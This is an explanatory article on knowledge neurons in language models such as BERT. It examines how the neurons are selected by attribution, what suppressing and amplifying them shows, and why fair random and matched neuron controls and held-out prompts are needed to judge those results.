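# Random-neuron controls for knowledge neurons: do selected neurons change factual predictions more than random ones?

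## What are knowledge neurons, and how are they suppressed and amplified?

A knowledge neuron is a single unit in a language model that a scoring method identifies as contributing to the model's answer about one particular fact, such as the capital of Ireland. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They studied BERT, an early Google language model that predicts missing words, and selected about four units per fact out of almost 37,000. Suppressing those units by switching them off made the correct answer less probable on average, and amplifying them by turning them up made it more probable.

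The "knowledge neuron thesis" is the broader idea that a language model recalls facts through the weights of certain layers, much as a program looks up entries in a table. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, consider the thesis an oversimplification at best. The selection method doesn't settle whether the thesis is true, because it finds neurons by their effect on a probability, and a neuron can have that effect without storing the fact.

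### The MLP block as a memory

A transformer, the type of network behind BERT and almost every language model since, turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention module first moves information between positions in the text, and then a two-layer network processes each position separately. These two-layer networks, called feed-forward networks or MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters.

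The first layer of the MLP block compares the incoming vector x with a long list of learned vectors, one per neuron, and produces one number for each: the neuron's activation. The second layer has another learned vector for each neuron. It adds these vectors up, each in proportion to its neuron's activation. Leaving out constant terms, with mᵢ for the activation of neuron i:

mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

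The function f lets large positive numbers through and maps negative ones to zero or close to it. An MLP neuron always contributes the same vector vᵢ, scaled by an amount that depends on the input.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) interpret this arithmetic as a memory, in which the vector kᵢ is a key that matches some pattern in the text and vᵢ is the value that the block retrieves when the pattern appears. To test this interpretation, they sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer language model and gave graduate students the 25 text fragments that activated each neuron most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. One neuron in the first layer responded to fragments ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to fragments about television shows.

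The evidence on values is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value vector into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether the top word was the one that followed the text fragment that activated the neuron most strongly. The match rate reached 3.5% in the upper layers and stayed close to zero in the lower layers. The upper-layer rate is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but the top word still did not match for the great majority of neurons.

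Their other measurements fit poorly with the idea that a few neurons store a fact. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least about 68% of the examples, the layer's top-ranked word differed from the top-ranked word of every individual neuron in it. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the key-value description, with the same formula, but the memory it describes combines hundreds of entries at every lookup.

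### Facts as fill-in-the-blank questions

Dai and colleagues write a fact as a triple of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). A cloze prompt states the fact but leaves out the tail, as in "The capital of Ireland is ___". BERT assigns each word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the blank. Following earlier work, they count a model as knowing a fact if it predicts the correct word. For simplicity, they use only single-word answers.

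Dai and colleagues used several prompts per fact, because a neuron that matters for one sentence may be responding to its wording. The prompts came from ParaRel, a dataset for which experts wrote several sentence templates per relation. For membership, the templates include "[X] is a member of [Y]", "[X] belongs to the organization of [Y]" and "[X] is affiliated with [Y]". Of ParaRel's 38 relations, they kept the 34 with at least four templates, which have 8.63 templates each on average. Filling in the entities produced 253,448 prompts for 27,738 facts, or about nine per fact.

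### How the selection works

The study uses BERT-base, which has 12 blocks with 3,072 MLP neurons each, for a total of 36,864 candidates. Each neuron has a separate activation at every token position, but Dai and colleagues look only at the position of the blank, where the model makes its prediction.

They first give every candidate neuron an attribution score on every prompt, using a method called integrated gradients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) designed it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to trace a network's output back to parts of its input, such as the pixels of an image. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as the input changes, and the method adds up the gradients from a baseline to the actual input. The gradient at the actual input alone can miss a cause entirely. In the paper's example, a function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat.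 At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x alone made the output 1. Integrated gradients counts the rise because it includes the gradients along the way to x = 2.

Dai and colleagues apply this to neurons. Let a be the neuron's actual activation on a prompt, and let P(z) be the probability of the correct answer when someone fixes that activation at z. With P′ for the slope of P, the attribution score is

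score = a × ∫₀¹ P′(t·a) dt

As t runs from 0 to 1, the activation rises from zero to its actual value. A computer can't evaluate the integral exactly, so Dai and colleagues replace it with a sum over 20 evenly spaced points:

score ≈ (a/20) × [P′(a/20) + P′(2a/20) + … + P′(a)]

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5% of the true integral, so 20 is at the low end of that range.

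For each prompt, Dai and colleagues then keep the neurons whose score exceeds 0.2 times the highest score on that prompt. Because this threshold is relative to the highest score, a prompt yields at least one neuron as long as any score is positive, even if that neuron matters little.

The last step compares results across paraphrases. The neurons that pass the threshold on one prompt may include what Dai and colleagues call false positives, which express grammar or word choice rather than the fact. They assume that sufficiently varied paraphrases share the real knowledge neurons but not the false positives, so they keep only neurons that pass on more than 70% of a fact's prompts. For each relation, they then raise or lower this 70% cutoff in steps of 5 percentage points until the average fact has between 2 and 5 neurons. The final average was 4.13. For (Ireland, capital, Dublin), the procedure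 left neuron 2,141 in layer 9 and neuron 1,122 in layer 10.

The procedure is designed to select a small number of neurons per fact, so that number doesn't measure how compactly BERT stores facts. The paraphrase filter can also keep neurons that aren't specific to the fact. All prompts for a fact share the same head entity and answer, so a neuron that makes "Dublin" more likely in any sentence about Ireland would pass, whether or not the sentence is about capitals. Negative examples, which express a different fact in the same way, would help, and they are on the to-do list of the open-source replication *knowledge-neurons*.

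Researchers also choose the thresholds. By default, the replication's evaluation script, *pararel_evaluate.py*, keeps neurons that score above 0.3 times the top score and recur in 30% of the prompts. Two teams using the knowledge neuron method can therefore select different neurons for the same fact.

### What the score measures

The formula looks more complicated than it is. Only one neuron varies in it, and adding up the slope of a function between two points gives the difference between its values at those points. Substituting u = t·a:

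score = ∫₀ᵃ P′(u) du = P(a) − P(0)

The score is the probability of the correct answer with the neuron intact minus the probability with the neuron set to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues prove the general result, which they call completeness, that the scores of all the inputs that vary add up to the total change in output. When only one input varies, as the neuron does here, its score equals the total change.

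If that were the calculation, the integral would be unnecessary, because one could set the neuron to zero, run the model once and subtract. The running time that Dai and colleagues report suggests that they computed something else. Scoring the neurons one at a time would take 36,864 × 20 × 9, or about 6.6 million, gradient computations for a fact with nine prompts. Doing that in the 13.3 seconds they report per fact would require about half a million gradients per second, far more than one could expect from the graphics cards they used.

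The time makes sense if the code scales all 3,072 neurons of a layer from zero to their actual values together, since one backward pass gives the gradient for every neuron in the layer. The number of backward passes then drops to 12 × 20 × 9 = 2,160. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) had already used whole-layer paths of this kind, in which a layer's activations change together as the input goes from a baseline to its actual value.

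With whole-layer scaling, the 3,072 scores in a layer still add up exactly to the probability with the layer intact minus the probability with the entire layer set to zero. But a single neuron's score no longer has to equal the effect of switching off that neuron alone.

A neuron's score can differ greatly from the effect of switching it off if the remaining neurons are enough to keep the probability high. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations w₁ and w₂ both equal to 6, and the correct answer's logit is 0.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ − 1. A logit is a raw score, which the model converts to a probability in a choice between two answers with the formula 1/(1 + e^−logit). The probability is 0.99 with both neurons intact, 0.88 with one at zero and 0.27 with both at zero. Whole-layer scaling divides the total loss of 0.72 equally, so each neuron scores 0.36, but switching off either one alone lowers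 the probability by only 0.11.

An exhaustive search would not have this problem. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) compare ways to find important neurons, and list a brute-force method called Zero-Out separately from the integrated-gradients method of Dai and colleagues. Later papers still use the single-neuron definition. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) gives it almost unchanged, and *Truth Neurons* (2025), which extends the search to attention modules, explains the score as the change in probability as one neuron's activation moves from its baseline to its actual value.

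### Suppression and amplification

After identifying the neurons for a fact, Dai and colleagues change all of their activations at once while the model runs, either setting them to zero (suppression) or doubling them (amplification). This doesn't change the model's weights, so the effect disappears when the intervention ends.

In the key-value formula, a neuron with activation a contributes a·vᵢ to the MLP block's output. Suppression removes that contribution, as Chang and colleagues point out, and amplification adds a second copy of it. The two operations therefore change the block's output by equal and opposite amounts. The rest of the network then processes the altered output, so their effects on the final prediction may not be equal and opposite.

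In a toy model with one neuron, let the correct answer's logit be 0.5w − 1, where w is the neuron's activation. Suppose the actual activation is 2.

| State of the neuron | Activation | Logit | Probability of the correct answer | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 0 | −1 | 0.27 | −46% |
| Intact | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Amplified | 4 | 1 | 0.73 | +46% |

The attribution score is 0.50 − 0.27 = 0.23, and the 20-step sum agrees to within 1%. The last column holds the quantity that most results in this field use, the relative change in probability. The replication script defines it as

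relative change = (probability after − probability before) / probability before

When a single neuron scored by the published formula is suppressed, the relative change in probability is the negative of its score divided by the starting probability. High-scoring neurons are therefore bound to produce large drops in a suppression test that reuses the same prompts, which is one reason a fair comparison with random neurons takes some care.

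Relative change can be large even when the probability barely moves. If the constant in the toy model is lowered from −1 to −5, the intact probability is 0.018 and amplification raises it to 0.047. That is a relative change of +164%, although the correct answer is still unlikely. Suppression cannot reduce a probability by more than 100%, but amplification can increase a tiny one by far more than that. A change in probability also does not show whether the model's top answer changed, which the replication script records separately.

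### Why the effect needs a comparison

Suppose suppressing four selected neurons lowers the probability of "Dublin" by 30%. This could happen even if those neurons don't carry the fact, because a transformer computes its answer from thousands of activations, and damage to any of them may lower the answer's probability. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the same worry about a popular test of attribution methods. The test alters the pixels with the highest scores and measures how much the network's output falls, but the output may fall only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. A hidden layer with some of its activations forced to zero may be just as unlike anything the layers above it received during training.

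Average changes in probability can mislead. Even if interfering with irrelevant neurons is equally likely to raise or lower the correct answer's logit, the average probability falls for facts the model is sure of and rises for facts it is unsure of. Suppose the logit rises by 1 on half of the prompts and falls by 1 on the other half. A probability that starts at 0.88 ends at 0.95 or 0.73, which average 0.84, a fall of about 4%. A probability that starts at 0.12 ends at 0.05 or 0.27, which average 0.16, a rise of 33%.

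A random-neuron control measures how much altering randomly chosen neurons changes factual predictions. The experimenter picks as many random neurons as were selected, zeroes or doubles their activations on the same prompts, and compares the change in probability with the change from the selected neurons.

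## What did the study that introduced knowledge neurons compare them with?

Dai and colleagues compared knowledge neurons mainly with the most active neurons in BERT. They used random neurons in only one experiment, in which they tried to replace one fact with another by editing weights. They did not include a random-neuron control for their best-known result, that suppressing knowledge neurons lowers the probability of the correct answer and amplifying them raises it.

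The first of the paper's two versions appeared in April 2021 and soon drew a detailed criticism online. Dai and colleagues published the final version in May 2022, with different comparisons and smaller effects.

### Comparison with the most active neurons

In the published version, suppressing a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and amplifying them raised it by 31.17%. For comparison, Dai and colleagues ranked neurons by their activation instead of their attribution score, but kept the rest of the selection procedure the same, including the paraphrase filter and the target of 2 to 5 neurons per fact. Suppressing these neurons lowered the probability by only 1.47%, and amplifying them also lowered it, by 1.27%. For one relation, which links a product to its developer, the correct answer became more likely after suppression.

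This comparison shows that strong activation is not enough to make a neuron matter for the answer. On web texts that mention both entities of a fact, the most active neurons had an average activation of 2.47, against 0.49 for the knowledge neurons. Switching off the most active neurons hardly changed the answer, even though it removes about five times as much activation. A more active neuron adds more to its block's output, but the lengths of the value vectors may differ, so the output removed may not be five times as large.

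The most active neurons are an unusual group, however, because many of them are the same from fact to fact. On average, two facts with the same relation share 1.23 knowledge neurons, and two facts with different relations share 0.09. For the most active neurons, the figures are 2.85 and 1.92. With about four neurons per fact, nearly half of the most active neurons for the capital of Ireland would also be among the most active for an unrelated fact. Their activation also barely depends on the text, averaging 2.31 on texts that mention only the head entity and 2.24 on randomly chosen ones.

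Neurons that are always on add nearly the same vector to every prediction, so they carry little information about whether the answer is Dublin or Cork. The 1.47% fall comes from removing a few of these neurons, so it is a poor guide to what a typical neuron does.

Some of the gap between 29% and 1.5% must also come from how Dai and colleagues chose the two groups, because the attribution score already reflects the probability that the suppression test measures, while the activation ranking ignores the answer. In the first version of the paper, they recognized a related problem in another experiment, where they considered it "somewhat unfair" to compare activations on the dataset they had used to find the neurons, so they collected new sentences. They describe no such step for suppression and amplification.

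A fall of 29% also leaves most of the original probability. If BERT gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.80, suppression with the average effect lowers it to 0.57, and "Dublin" is still the top answer. Dai and colleagues don't report how often the top answer changed. They call the experiments a proof of concept and note that controlling the answer takes more neurons when a relation's knowledge neurons are more widely distributed.

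### Are the neurons specific to one fact?

Knowledge neurons overlap little between relations, which suggests that they are more specific than highly active neurons. But facts within the same relation share about 30% of their knowledge neurons, and some of the published examples share more.

In the first version, Dai and colleagues list both knowledge neurons for (Ireland, capital, Dublin) among the neurons for (Azerbaijan, capital, Baku). They also list one of the two for a composer's place of birth, Vienna. The two versions used different thresholds but studied the same model. All three answers are capital cities, so these neurons may simply raise the probability of capital cities as answers. They can't explain why BERT gives Dublin rather than Baku as Ireland's capital, because the procedure selected the same pair for both facts.

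To find out which texts activate knowledge neurons, Dai and colleagues collected about 476,000 texts with the Bing search engine. Some texts contained both the head and the tail entity of a fact, and the researchers blanked out the tail. Others contained only the head entity, and the researchers blanked out random words. The average activation of knowledge neurons was 0.485 on texts with both entities, 0.019 on texts with only the head entity, and −0.018 on randomly sampled prompts.

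This result shows that the neurons also respond to text other than the sentence templates used to find them. But the two kinds of text differ in the type of word that is missing, as well as in whether they express the fact. When the fact is about which city is a capital, the missing word is the city's name, whereas a random missing word could be anything. A neuron that becomes active whenever a city name is missing would produce the same pattern.

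The individual examples offer a better comparison because the missing word is the same in each. For the capital of Ireland, the average activation was 5.77 on a text that describes Dublin as the country's capital and largest city, 1.27 on one that describes it as Ireland's most iconic destination, and −0.30 on another tourism text. The neurons do seem to respond to the idea of a capital. But these are extreme cases, since Dai and colleagues show only the two texts with the highest activation and the two with the lowest for each example fact. The procedure had also selected the neurons using sentences about capitals, so lower activation on texts without that word is unsurprising.

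### Random neurons in the updating test

Dai and colleagues also tried to change what BERT answers by editing its weights. Suppose the aim is to replace the answer t with t′. They edited the value vector vᵢ of each selected neuron as follows:

new vᵢ = vᵢ − t + 8t′

Here t and t′ are the word embeddings of the two answers, meaning the vectors that represent those words in the model. BERT also uses word embeddings to score possible answers in its final step, so adding t′ to an MLP block's output tends to make the new answer more likely.

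For each relation, "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" sampled ten facts that BERT knew and replaced each fact's answer with a random one of the same type, such as another city. To protect other facts, the study kept only knowledge neurons shared by fewer than 10% of the relation's facts. It then edited about four neurons per fact and repeated the procedure with the same number of random neurons.

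| Result | Knowledge neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's original answer changed | 48.5% | 4.7% |
| The intended answer became the top prediction | 34.4% | 0.0% |
| Increase in perplexity, same relation | 8.4 | 10.1 |
| Increase in perplexity, other relations | 7.2 | 4.3 |

The difference in success is far too large to be chance. In 340 edits (ten facts for each of 34 relations), changing random neurons never produced the intended answer. Editing knowledge neurons still failed about two times in three. The old answer remained the model's top prediction in 51.5% of cases, and a third answer replaced it in another 14.1%.

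The edit was unlikely to work on random neurons. If a neuron has activation m on a prompt, the edit changes the MLP block's output by m × (8t′ − t), so it does almost nothing when m is close to zero. Knowledge neurons, by contrast, must be active on the prompts for the fact, because their activation is a factor in the attribution score. The test therefore doesn't distinguish neurons that store a fact from neurons that are just active on prompts about it.

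The most active neurons would have been a useful comparison in the updating test. Adding 8t′ to neurons that are always active might also produce the new answer, but it would probably produce that answer for unrelated prompts too. Dai and colleagues had already identified these neurons for the suppression test, but they report no updating results for them.

Perplexity, which measures the damage to other facts, is one divided by the geometric mean probability of the correct word, so a higher number means worse predictions. On other facts with the same relation, editing knowledge neurons did slightly less damage than editing random ones, perhaps because of the 10% filter. Dai and colleagues conclude that the edits have "little negative influence on other knowledge predictions", but on facts with different relations, editing knowledge neurons did about two-thirds more damage than editing random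 ones.

### Erasing whole relations

In a second editing experiment, Dai and colleagues tried to remove four relations that express potentially private information. For each relation, they took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among the knowledge neurons of its facts and set their value vectors to zero. They measured perplexity before and after.

| Erased relation | Perplexity on the erased relation | Perplexity on other relations |
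|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 (+106.6%) | 120.3 → 121.6 (+1.1%) |
| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 (+36.7%) | 143.6 → 149.5 (+4.2%) |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 (+128.2%) | 120.1 → 125.3 (+4.3%) |
| Work location | 58 → 140 (+141.2%) | 138.0 → 151.9 (+10.1%) |

Erasing the 20 neurons did much more damage to the erased relation than to the others, so these neurons matter more for that relation than for the average one. But the experiment has no random comparison, so its figures don't show how much damage erasing 20 random neurons would have done to the erased relation or to the others.

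For two of the relations, there was also little knowledge to erase. A perplexity of 1,450 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.07% for the correct birthplace. In the first version, Dai and colleagues report that before any erasure, BERT named the right birthplace in only 2.6% of cases and the right occupation in 1.1%. Citizenship is a better test, because BERT got 43% of the answers right, but erasing had the smallest effect on that relation. In the published version, the typical probability of the correct country fell from about 3.6% to 2.6%.

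The 10.1% increase is also an average over other relations, and a few of them may account for most of it. If the 20 neurons for work location make place names more likely in general, the increase could come mostly from relations whose answers are also places, such as birthplaces and capitals.

### The 2021 criticism

The first version used another comparison for suppression and amplification. Dai and colleagues changed a fact's knowledge neurons and measured the effect on both that fact and a randomly sampled, unrelated one. Suppression lowered the probability of the correct answer by 37.03% for the original fact and by 0.39% for the unrelated one. Amplification raised it by 46.42% for the original fact and lowered it by 0.15% for the unrelated one. They concluded from this that knowledge neurons are "exclusive to their corresponding factual knowledge".

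These effects are larger than those in the published version, but the first version also selected more neurons per fact (5.99, compared with 4.13). Suppression lowered the probability by about 6% per neuron in the first version and 7% in the published version, so the smaller total effect in the published version doesn't mean that the result had weakened.

A critic in an online discussion of the first version agreed that the neurons matter more for their own fact than for typical inputs. If losing any six neurons ruined BERT's answers, its answers about unrelated facts would have gotten much worse too. But the critic saw no evidence that the neurons do nothing else, and argued that even the 0.4% loss on unrelated facts was suspiciously large.

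The argument relies on dropout, a training technique that sets a random share of a network's units to zero at each step so that the network doesn't depend on any one of them. BERT was trained with a dropout rate of 10%, so the critic reasoned that it should work reasonably well with 10% of its MLP neurons missing. Dai and colleagues had removed about 0.02% of the neurons, which lowered the probability of the correct answer on unrelated facts by 0.4%. The critic wrote that extrapolating this loss to 10% of the neurons would make the correct answer 50 times less likely. If removing random neurons does much less harm than that, knowledge neurons must be unusually important for other facts as well.

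The arithmetic is wrong. Removing 10% of the neurons in steps of 0.02% takes 500 steps, and each step leaves 99.6% of the probability:

0.996⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

That is about a sevenfold fall, or about elevenfold with the paper's more exact figures (0.39% for 5.99 neurons out of 36,864). A fiftyfold fall would require a loss of almost 0.8% per step.

A sevenfold fall would still be severe, so the error weakens the argument without refuting it. A bigger problem is that BERT applies dropout to the MLP block's 768-number output vector, not to the 3,072 neurons inside the block, so training never directly required it to cope with missing MLP neurons. The extrapolation also assumes that every further step does the same proportional damage, which nobody had tested. And if the neurons were useful for unrelated facts, amplifying them should make those answers more likely, but it made them slightly less likely.

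Suppressing six random neurons and measuring the change would have been a much more direct test, but neither version of the paper reports doing this. The published version replaces the unrelated-fact comparison with a comparison to the most active neurons. Its closest evidence comes from the updating test, where editing knowledge neurons harmed other relations more than editing random neurons did. This fits the critic's suspicion, although writing a new answer into a neuron is different from switching it off.

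The published version answers several of the other objections:

- **Updating facts:** The first version supported its updating method with only three examples, such as changing Steve Jobs's employer from Microsoft to Apple. In all three, the edit corrected a wrong answer, and the critic suspected that BERT already considered the right one fairly likely. The later experiment uses random replacement answers and reports a success rate. It doesn't meet the critic's further objection that writing a new answer into any *active* neuron should make that answer more likely.
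- **Erasing relations:** The first version replaced value vectors with the embedding of a marker for unknown words, which the critic thought might disrupt the model in its own right. It also measured accuracy on the erased relation but perplexity on the others. The published version uses zero vectors and measures perplexity on both.
- **The attribution method:** The critic doubted that the choice of method mattered and expected any reasonable one to work. The most active neurons show that ranking by activation alone doesn't. The critic's own suggestion, a direct search for neurons whose removal harms the answer, remained untested in the paper.

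The objection to amplification remains. Doubling a neuron's activation from a to 2a changes the probability of the correct answer by roughly a × P′(a), where P′(a) is the slope at a. The attribution score is a times the average slope between zero and a. Unless the slope changes a lot as the activation rises, doubling a high-scoring neuron's activation will therefore raise the probability, whether the neuron stores the fact or affects the answer for some other reason. The critic thought the large increase might even count slightly against a lookup, since a model that has already retrieved a fact should have less to gain from a stronger signal. That point is weaker, because BERT often gives the correct answer a low probability, which leaves plenty of room for it to rise.

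## What makes a comparison with random neurons fair?

Almost any method of selecting important neurons will find ones that change factual predictions more than neurons drawn at random from the whole network. A fair comparison therefore uses control neurons that resemble the selected ones in layer, activation and weight size. It also tests both groups on prompts that weren't used in the selection, and includes enough random sets to show how much their effects vary.

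### Why random neurons are easy to beat

Suppose 100 of BERT's 36,864 MLP neurons matter for the answer "Dublin". The probability that four random neurons include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 100/36,864)⁴ ≈ 0.011

About 99% of random sets therefore contain no neuron that affects the answer. An attribution method could pick the four least important of the 100 that do and still beat nearly every random set. Beating random sets shows that the method found neurons that affect the answer, but not that these four matter more than the other 96, or why they matter.

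Many random neurons can't affect the prediction on a given prompt, because their activation is already zero. If a quarter of the neurons are active, within the range Geva and colleagues measured, nearly a third of random sets of four contain no active neuron (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). Knowledge neurons, by contrast, are always active on the prompts used to select them.

### Selecting and testing on the same prompts

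Under the published formula, a neuron's attribution score is the effect of suppressing it. Suppressing the highest-scoring neurons on the same prompts therefore largely repeats the measurement that selected them, which favors them over random neurons.

This advantage exists even if no neuron has a lasting connection to the fact. Suppose each neuron's effect on a prompt is noise drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. The four largest of 36,864 such effects average about 3.9 standard deviations, while four random ones average zero. On a new prompt, the selected neurons would average zero too. Dai and colleagues' paraphrase filter makes it less likely that neurons are selected by chance, but it doesn't replace a test on new prompts.

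The remedy is to hold some prompts back, for example by selecting neurons with six of a fact's nine paraphrases and testing them on the other three. Interpretability researchers don't yet do this routinely. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) points out that they usually study a circuit, a group of model components that together perform a task, only on the prompt format they used to find it. There is no prior reason to expect the circuit to work the same way on other formats.

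Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did hold examples back. For each of six tasks, they selected neurons with 1,000 examples and measured accuracy on 200 others. They then compared the selected set with a random set of the same size:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the selected set) / accuracy of the intact model

On held-out examples, the selected neurons can fail to change predictions more than random ones do. In one task, the model must work out which of two people in a sentence received something, and suppressing the neurons selected for this task left accuracy unchanged. Necessity was clearly positive for most of the other tasks. Because the selected neurons could have failed this test, these results are stronger evidence than the same results on the selection examples would be.

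Even on the original prompts, suppressing a set of high-scoring neurons doesn't always have the effect their individual scores suggest. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied the method of Dai and colleagues to a single layer on 20 prompts and suppressed each prompt's top 20 neurons together. The probability of the correct answer rose by an average of 8 percentage points. According to the paper, these neurons favor function words such as "the", so suppressing them leaves more probability for the factual answer. The test was small and covered only one layer, but it's a good reason to measure a set's joint effect rather than add up its scores.

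Amplification is less circular than suppression, because the score covers activations only up to the actual value and doubling the activation goes beyond it. But the slope usually changes little at that point, so amplification also needs held-out prompts.

### Controls that resemble the selected neurons

Testing on held-out prompts accounts for luck in selecting the neurons, but not for other differences between knowledge neurons and random ones. The experimenter needs matched controls for those differences, each of which rules out one alternative explanation.

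| Control neurons | What a win over them rules out |
|---|---|
| From the same layers | Any neurons in those layers would have the same effect |
| From the same type of module, such as MLP or attention | That type of module is simply more fragile |
| With similar activation on the prompt | Removing any strong signal would have the same effect |
| With a similar weight norm (the length of the neuron's weight vector) | Neurons with large weights matter for everything |
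| Selected for a different fact | The neurons help with many facts, or with all answers of one type |

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses a matching method that researchers could easily adapt. The study removed 1,000 individual weights from a model. To build the control, it sorted the weights in each matrix into ten equal groups by size, then drew as many unselected weights from each group as there were selected ones. For knowledge neurons, one could sort each layer's neurons into ten groups by activation and ten by weight norm. If the two properties are unrelated, this gives about 31 BERT neurons per combination. Even if all four selected neurons fell into the same combination, the remaining 27 would allow more than 17,000 control sets of four. Matching is harder at the extremes, since no other neuron in a layer is as active as the most active one, so the experimenter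 should also report how close the match is.

Weight norm matters because a network's accuracy can depend on a small share of neurons with large weights. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) removed groups of neurons from two image classifiers based on the size of the neurons' weights. Removing the top 10% reduced accuracy to about 10% on a ten-category test, the same as guessing, and 20 rounds of retraining didn't restore it. Retraining did restore accuracy after any other group was removed. In such a network, an attribution method that happened to favor large weights would seem to perform well compared with uniform random draws.

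Activation and weight norm can also be combined, since together they determine the size of the vector that suppression removes from the MLP block's output. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matched on this size, but for features rather than neurons. Features are directions that a second network learns to break a model's internal state into more interpretable parts. The selected features were those active both when a model answered directly and when it reasoned step by step first.

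Removing those features lowered the answer's probability far more than removing random active features, even when the removed vectors were similar in size. But removing the same number of features with the largest activations lowered the probability slightly more. Wang and colleagues see this as a good result, since they hadn't selected their features for activation. It also shows that a set of features can outperform several kinds of random control without outperforming a simple ranking by activation.

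#### Neurons selected for another fact

The hardest control to beat should be neurons that the same method selects for a different fact. *Darkness Visible* found eight neurons that were each among the top 20 on 16 to 19 of its 20 prompts, although the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". If such neurons make correct answers more likely in general, they will change predictions more than random neurons do on almost every fact, without being specific to any.

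When Li and Subramani selected whole MLP blocks and attention heads instead of single neurons, removing the selected set generally did more damage than removing a random one. But with their main attribution method, removing the components selected for other tasks did nearly as much damage, which a random control alone would not have shown. The average difference was only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 29.4 points for individual MLP neurons.

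In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) also found that neurons can be quite specific to one kind of task. They selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six large models. Disabling the neurons for one task, such as a type of arithmetic, lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks of the same kind and by 2.5% on tasks of a different kind, such as reasoning about people's emotions.

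Those comparisons are between broad abilities, but telling Ireland's capital from Azerbaijan's is a much finer distinction, and Dai and colleagues' first version lists the same two neurons for both. A good test of the neurons selected for one capital would use those for another capital as one control and those for an unrelated fact as a second. The experimenter should keep neurons that appear in both sets, because if two facts share all their neurons, the test should find no difference between them, and removing the shared neurons would hide that.

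### A worked case: keystone neurons

In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran more of these controls than most studies do. They looked for "keystone neurons", a tiny set that a language model needs for nearly everything. They gave each model four prompts (on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and a multilingual task) and ranked the neurons that were among the most active on all four. They then suppressed more and more neurons from the top of the ranking until the model broke down. They count rows and columns of the attention matrices as neurons, along with MLP neurons, so Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.25 million.

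In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the keystone set has 90 neurons. The table shows the model's accuracy on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (Math500), multilingual tasks (MGSM) and coding (EvalPlus).

| Intervention | Neurons | MMLU | Math500 | MGSM | EvalPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.3% | 49.6% | 79.2% | 53.2% |
| Suppress keystone neurons | 90 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Suppress random neurons | 90 | 70.6% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 54.5% |
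| Suppress random neurons from the MLP input matrices | 90 | 71.6% | 45.0% | 79.6% | 54.5% |
| Suppress neurons with large weight norms | 90 | 67.6% | 29.5% | 64.5% | 44.3% |
| Suppress random neurons | 14,272 | 49.7% | 13.0% | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| Suppress random neurons | 144,064 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Replace each keystone neuron with a random one from the same layer and module | 90 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

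The module control makes little difference. Ji and colleagues repeated it for each type of matrix, and in Llama no random set lowered any score by more than 5 percentage points. The largest drop in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came from a random set in one of the attention module's matrices, which lowered the mathematics score from 74.8% to 62.8%.

High weight norm is a much stricter control. In the same Qwen model, a uniformly random set lowered the mathematics score to 68.8%, but an equally large set with high weight norms lowered it to 10.8%. Most of the damage to that score is therefore possible without keystone neurons. The keystone set still stands out because it lowers every score to zero, but comparing it only with uniformly random sets would have greatly exaggerated how unusual it is.

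The sweep measures how many random neurons it takes to match the effect of the selected ones. Ji and colleagues suppressed ever larger random sets in Llama until they matched the keystone result, which took 144,064 neurons, 1,600 times the size of the selected set. This ratio is easier to interpret than "more than random", and it works even when the selected set has the largest possible effect. A knowledge-neuron study could report how many random neurons must be suppressed to lower the probability of "Dublin" as much as suppressing the four selected ones does.

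Unlike the other controls, the replacement experiment in the last row tests whether the model breaks down only because some activations are exactly zero. It puts ordinary neurons where the keystone neurons were, instead of suppressing a random set. The model still breaks down, so zeroing isn't the sole cause.

Ji and colleagues chose the size of the keystone set by looking for a collapse, and measured the collapse with the same tests, so the result partly reflects how they chose the set. That can hardly explain a 1,600-fold difference, but it would matter for a smaller one. They also have no control for activation, such as neurons that are just as active on mathematics prompts but quiet on the others. Guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would give 25%, so a score of 0% probably means the model stopped producing usable answers, which isn't the same as losing its knowledge. In Qwen3-8B,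 all four scores fell to zero while perplexity on ordinary web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5.

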